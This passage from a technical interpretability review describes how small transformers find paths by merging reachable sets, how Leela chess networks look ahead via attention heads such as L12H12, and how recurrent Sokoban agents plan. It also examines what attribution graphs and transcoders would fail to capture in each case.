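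Finally, they worked up from the first layer, checking that each token could already have received the information its head was using, and discarded operations that didn't lead to the output.

Saparov and colleagues call the algorithm they found path merging. The token for each vertex stores the set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, the token attends to a vertex at the edge of its own set and adds that vertex's set to its own. The model does this for all vertices at once. (It can also work backwards, storing the vertices from which each vertex can be reached.)

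Saparov and colleagues tested this explanation on 2,000 maps. They counted an answer as explained only if an unbroken series of merges brought every vertex on the path to the final position. Path merging explained almost all of the trained models' answers, while the same analysis did not find it in an untrained model. This is strong evidence that the merges occur, but it doesn't exclude other mechanisms, because the analysis discards operations that are neither merges nor copies from vertices connected to the start or goal. They acknowledge that the model might also use heuristics on some inputs.

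The method takes a lot of compute. A six-layer model with one head per layer and 128 input tokens has 6 × 128² = 98,304 attention weights, and each map requires that many forward passes for every input feature tested.

The models also became harder to train as the maps grew. With eight layers and a fixed amount of training, hardly any of the 14 random starting points produced a model that learned the task on the largest maps. Making the models bigger didn't clearly help, and letting them write out intermediate steps didn't solve the problem. A three-layer model could learn to continue a depth-first search at every map size tested, but it still struggled more on larger maps. These are small models trained from scratch, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones, or other training methods, might do better.

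### Three merges along a chain

Suppose the map contains the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → … → 9, with 1 as the start and 9 as the goal. This is what happens at the token for vertex 1:

| Stage | Token 1 attends to | Vertices added | Reachable from 1 | Steps covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the arrows | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First merge | 2 | 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Second merge | 3 | 4 and 5 | 2 to 5 | 4 |
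| Third merge | 5 | 6 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 8 |

The reach doubles each time because the other tokens have been merging too. When token 1 attends to token 5 in the third merge, token 5 has already collected 6 to 9. After $k$ merges, the reach can be up to $2^k$ steps. Following one arrow at a time would take seven merges instead of three. The trained model didn't always merge the largest sets available, probably because it had more layers than it needed.

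This chain alone doesn't require a search, since only one arrow leaves vertex 1. But suppose a second arrow leads from 1 to 10, followed by a chain from 10 to 17. The model then has to choose between 2 and 10. After three merges, token 2's set contains the goal, 9, and token 10's doesn't, so the answer is 2. Vertices 2 and 10 are the candidates, checking whether their sets contain 9 is the evaluation, and answering 2 is the selection.

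### What an attribution graph would leave out

Nobody seems to have published an attribution graph of this network. What follows is inferred from how the method works and has not been tested experimentally.

Frozen attention would hide the most important part of each merge, the match that determines where a token attends. In the third merge, token 1 attends to token 5 because vertex 5 is in token 1's set. The graph could show vertices 6 to 9 arriving from token 5, but not that match.

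If we remove the arrow from 4 to 5, token 1's set in the original model ends at 4, so it no longer matches token 5, and vertex 9 never reaches token 1. In the frozen graph, token 1 still attends to token 5 and receives vertices 6 to 9. The frozen graph would therefore wrongly predict that 9 is still reachable. QK attributions, which break an attention score into pairs of features, could show the missing match, but a reader would need them for every merge.

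The merges themselves might also be missing from the graph. The nodes in an attribution graph are MLP features, and Saparov and colleagues describe merging as something attention does. If no MLP feature takes part in a merge, the graph has no node for it. Information about vertex 9 starts at token 8 and moves to token 7 in the first merge, token 5 in the second and token 1 in the third. With attention frozen, these three moves form a single linear path, which the graph would represent as one edge from token 8 to whichever node uses the result. This could happen even with perfect per-layer transcoders.

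A cross-layer transcoder could shorten the computation further, but only to a limited extent. Before the third merge, token 1 has no information about vertex 9, so an early feature at that token can't write that 9 is reachable. A transcoder trained on the same map many times could get around this by storing the answer and linking the start directly to the goal. Such repetition is unlikely here, because Saparov and colleagues generated new maps throughout training.

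An error node could also break the chain of merges. Suppose an MLP processes the sets after each merge, and the transcoder fails to reconstruct the MLP's output after the second merge. The same MLP acts on every token, so the transcoder could fail at both token 1 and token 5. A reader tracing back from the answer would find the third merge, which joins 2–5 to 6–9, but not where either set came from. The reader would need to see at least two successive merges to recognize the doubling.

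Pruning would probably remove the rejected branch, just as it can remove a candidate rhyme that the model doesn't use. If the sets for the vertices from 10 to 17 have little influence on the answer "2", they will drop out of the graph, leaving a single path straight to the goal.

Comparing maps is also a problem, because if we renumber the vertices, the model runs the same algorithm on different features. A map with 41 vertices has 41 × 40 = 1,640 possible facts of the form "this vertex is reachable from that one", and two maps with the same shape might share none of them. Saparov and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying each attention operation according to how the two tokens' sets are related, regardless of the vertex numbers. Researchers could do the same with attribution graphs that include QK attributions, but they would first have to suspect that the model was merging sets.

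Such a graph could still show that tokens along the path contribute to the answer, and a well-labelled feature might reveal that the model represents reachability. A researcher could then delete arrows from the map one at a time and check whether the original model's answer changes. This test needs no transcoder and would reveal more about the search than the frozen edges do.

### Attribution graphs of path-finding models

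Two papers have applied transcoders to similar tasks, but neither studied a network whose search algorithm was already known. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025), Dai, Lo and colleagues trained five-layer transformers to find paths and built attribution graphs for them. In one example, where the path from 4 to 7 goes through 5, the attribution graph for the answer "5" shows the model combining the connection between 4 and 5 with the one between 5 and 7. On sparse maps this mostly happened in the first two layers, while on denser maps the model relied more on layer 3.

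This looks like a path merge, but the path has only two steps. A model that doubled its reach and a model that followed one connection at a time would each need one merge, so the graph is consistent with both. *GraphGhost* (2025) also traced a five-layer transformer with transcoders, using paths of length 3, but both methods cover three steps in two merges. The methods first differ at four steps, where doubling takes two merges and following single connections takes three.

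Memorization makes the graphs harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues took all their training problems from parts of one larger map. With a 10-vertex map, the models learned to find correct paths when the prompt gave only the start and the goal, before they reliably kept to the connections in prompts that included them. On a 50-vertex map, their paths were more often valid on the full map than on the part they had been given. The graph for "5" could therefore show recall as well as search. Dai and colleagues support their account with example graphs and with counts of how many traced tokens are relevant to the answer, but this evidence can't separate recall from search. They say that the limitations of circuit tracing on these tasks need more investigation.

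### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test because the network learned to play well on a task that nobody designed to require search. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It outputs a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass.

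Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's moves separately, so the checkmate is the third move. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about the rook on h4 has to reach the part of the network that chooses the first move.

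Their first experiment was activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced one square's activation in one layer with its activation from the altered position. In layer 10, doing this on the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's target and the squares that had been altered, the largest effect averaged only 0.55.

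A second set of experiments studied attention heads, including L12H12, which often attends from the first move's target square to the third move's. Zeroing that single weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a far smaller effect.

Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They took the heads for the piece that would be standing on the third move's target square and blocked them from carrying information out of that square. In 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that Leela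 uses the matching heads to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

They also trained a probe to predict the third move from Leela's activations. It identified the target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

The findings about how future moves affect the current one therefore depend on attention heads that carry information between squares. The patching and probing results, which show that the network stores information about the third move on that move's target square, don't depend on any particular head, though the researchers modelled the probe on L12H12's attention score.

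### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The probe also detected the seventh move, but with low accuracy. Head L12H12 carried information from the fifth move as well as the third, mainly in positions leading to checkmate. Another head, L12H17, seems to play a similar role in longer lines without a checkmate.

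The results varied a lot by puzzle type. L12H12 was most important when the opponent captured on the first move's destination square and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Leela might look ahead less in those positions, or it might spread the computation over many heads.

Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles in which Leela gives each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The attention head L12H12 also moved information back along each line separately.

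This is good evidence that Leela evaluates two candidate moves by what they lead to, but weaker evidence that the network compares them internally, because all the moves share one softmax. If two moves have equal logits and patching lowers one of them by 1, the other rises from 50% to 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 73% without any change to its own logit. The network could therefore score the two lines independently, with the comparison happening only in the softmax.

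Whether this should be called search is disputed. The LessWrong post *evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural network* (2024) uses as its standard what players call calculation, which is playing out moves mentally and evaluating the resulting position. Cruz, too, can't rule out that Leela relies on sophisticated pattern matching.

### What a graph of Leela would show

An attribution graph could capture part of this. An edge from a feature on h4 to one on g6 would include the information L12H12 moves between the two squares, so the graph might predict roughly what happens when that attention weight is set to zero. It would not explain why the head attends to h4 rather than another square, and that choice of square is how Leela singles out this line of play.

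QK attributions would help less in Leela than in a language model, because pairs of features account for only part of each attention score. Before the softmax, Leela adds the output of an extra MLP, which reads the whole board, to the usual query-key dot product. For head L12H12, at least, the dot product alone is enough to identify the third move's target square.

Leela also does unusually much with attention. It has 24 heads in each layer, but its MLPs have only 1,024 neurons where a typical transformer of its width would have 3,072. A transcoder that replaces only the MLPs would therefore cover less of the computation. Something similar may apply to language models when they plan. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models to rearrange piles of colored blocks. Around the layers where the answer settled, they could read it from the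 output of attention much more often than from the output of the MLPs. (Earlier MLPs may still have helped to compute what attention then delivered.)

Even a complete graph of the chosen move could miss the look-ahead when Leela doesn't act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output head to the activations of each layer to see which move the network would have chosen there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but Leela finally chose another.

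Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. In 61.6% of them, cutting the same attention weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than cutting all the head's other weights, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention block, so the final MLP must have moved it out of first place. The winning move was usually a sacrifice, while Leela tended to choose a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

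Leela computes the logit of each move from the squares where that move starts and ends. A graph traced from the quiet move would explain that move's high logit, but could easily leave out the look-ahead that supported the sacrifice. A reader would have to trace the sacrifice as well. In one example, the correct move, a checkmate in two, ended with a probability of 5.8%. The usual rule is to include outputs until they cover 95% of the probability, so that move would still get a node, but a less likely one might not.

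### Transcoders on chess networks

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), by Lin, Jin and colleagues, comes closest to a transcoder study of a network known to look ahead. They replaced the MLPs of a newer Leela network, BT4, with per-layer transcoders and its attention layers with Lorsa, the sparse attention described earlier. To draw edges, they removed one feature and measured the effect on another while the rest of the network ran normally, with attention free to change rather than frozen. These edges include effects on where attention goes, but they mix direct and indirect effects and, unlike the edges of an ordinary attribution graph, don't add up exactly.

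In the main example, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from the d3 square to the h7 square. When the researchers cut this connection for all three features, the probability of the checkmate fell only to 23.35%. Pushing the features well beyond removal reduced it to 0.7%, but such a strong intervention is weaker evidence of how the network normally works. Because several layers carry the same information, any one feature would look unimportant if tested alone.

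They also found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook. When they copied it onto h7, as if a rook were protecting the pawn there, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.32%. This is part of an evaluation, because the feature represents a fact about the position that makes the candidate move better or worse.

Lin and colleagues then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two most likely moves in many positions. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their distinct features, or about 13. In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but those for the rival move by only 1.8%.

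BT4 seems to evaluate its candidate moves in parallel, with little interaction between them, which fits the suspicion that the softmax does most of the comparing. If so, a graph of one move would show how the network evaluated that move but not a comparison with the others, because no feature represents one. A reader who expected a search to include a feature for "this move is better than that one" would wrongly conclude that the network wasn't comparing moves.

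Lin and colleagues report that another of their examples recovers the look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues and shows more of the computation around it. This is encouraging, but it is one example from a different network. No published study seems to have trained transcoders on the path-merging models or on the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, and then checked the resulting graphs against the known mechanism.

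Coverage can also be a problem in chess. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on only the fourth and fifth layers of the chess network Maia-3, partly to save compute and partly because those layers seemed the most interpretable. A transcoder restricted to the same layers of Leela would miss the transfer in L12H12.

### Planning over time in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get them stuck. Several groups have studied recurrent networks that learned to play it. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly to an internal state, so it can repeat a step that a transformer has to learn separately in every layer. The best-studied of these networks has three layers and runs them three times before each action.

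In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues trained simple probes on this state to predict, for each square of the board, which way the player would move there and which way a box would be pushed. Together, the predictions map the planned route. Because the state has the same format after every repetition, the same probes can follow the plan as the network extends and corrects it. Changing the state along the probes' directions changed what the network did, so it was using these plans. The paper compares the process to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

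Recurrence also allows a test that needs no access to the network's internals. In *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave such a network extra steps to compute before its first move, and it solved more levels. Without the extra steps, it often wastes moves at the start of a level, apparently to gain time to compute. Researchers can't give a transformer more layers for a hard position in the same way.

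Several problems with attribution graphs would be smaller in a network that repeats the same layer. One transcoder could work for every repetition, so the same feature could appear each time the network repeated a step, and the loop would be visible in the graph. In the path-merging transformer, by contrast, each merge has its own weights and transcoder features.
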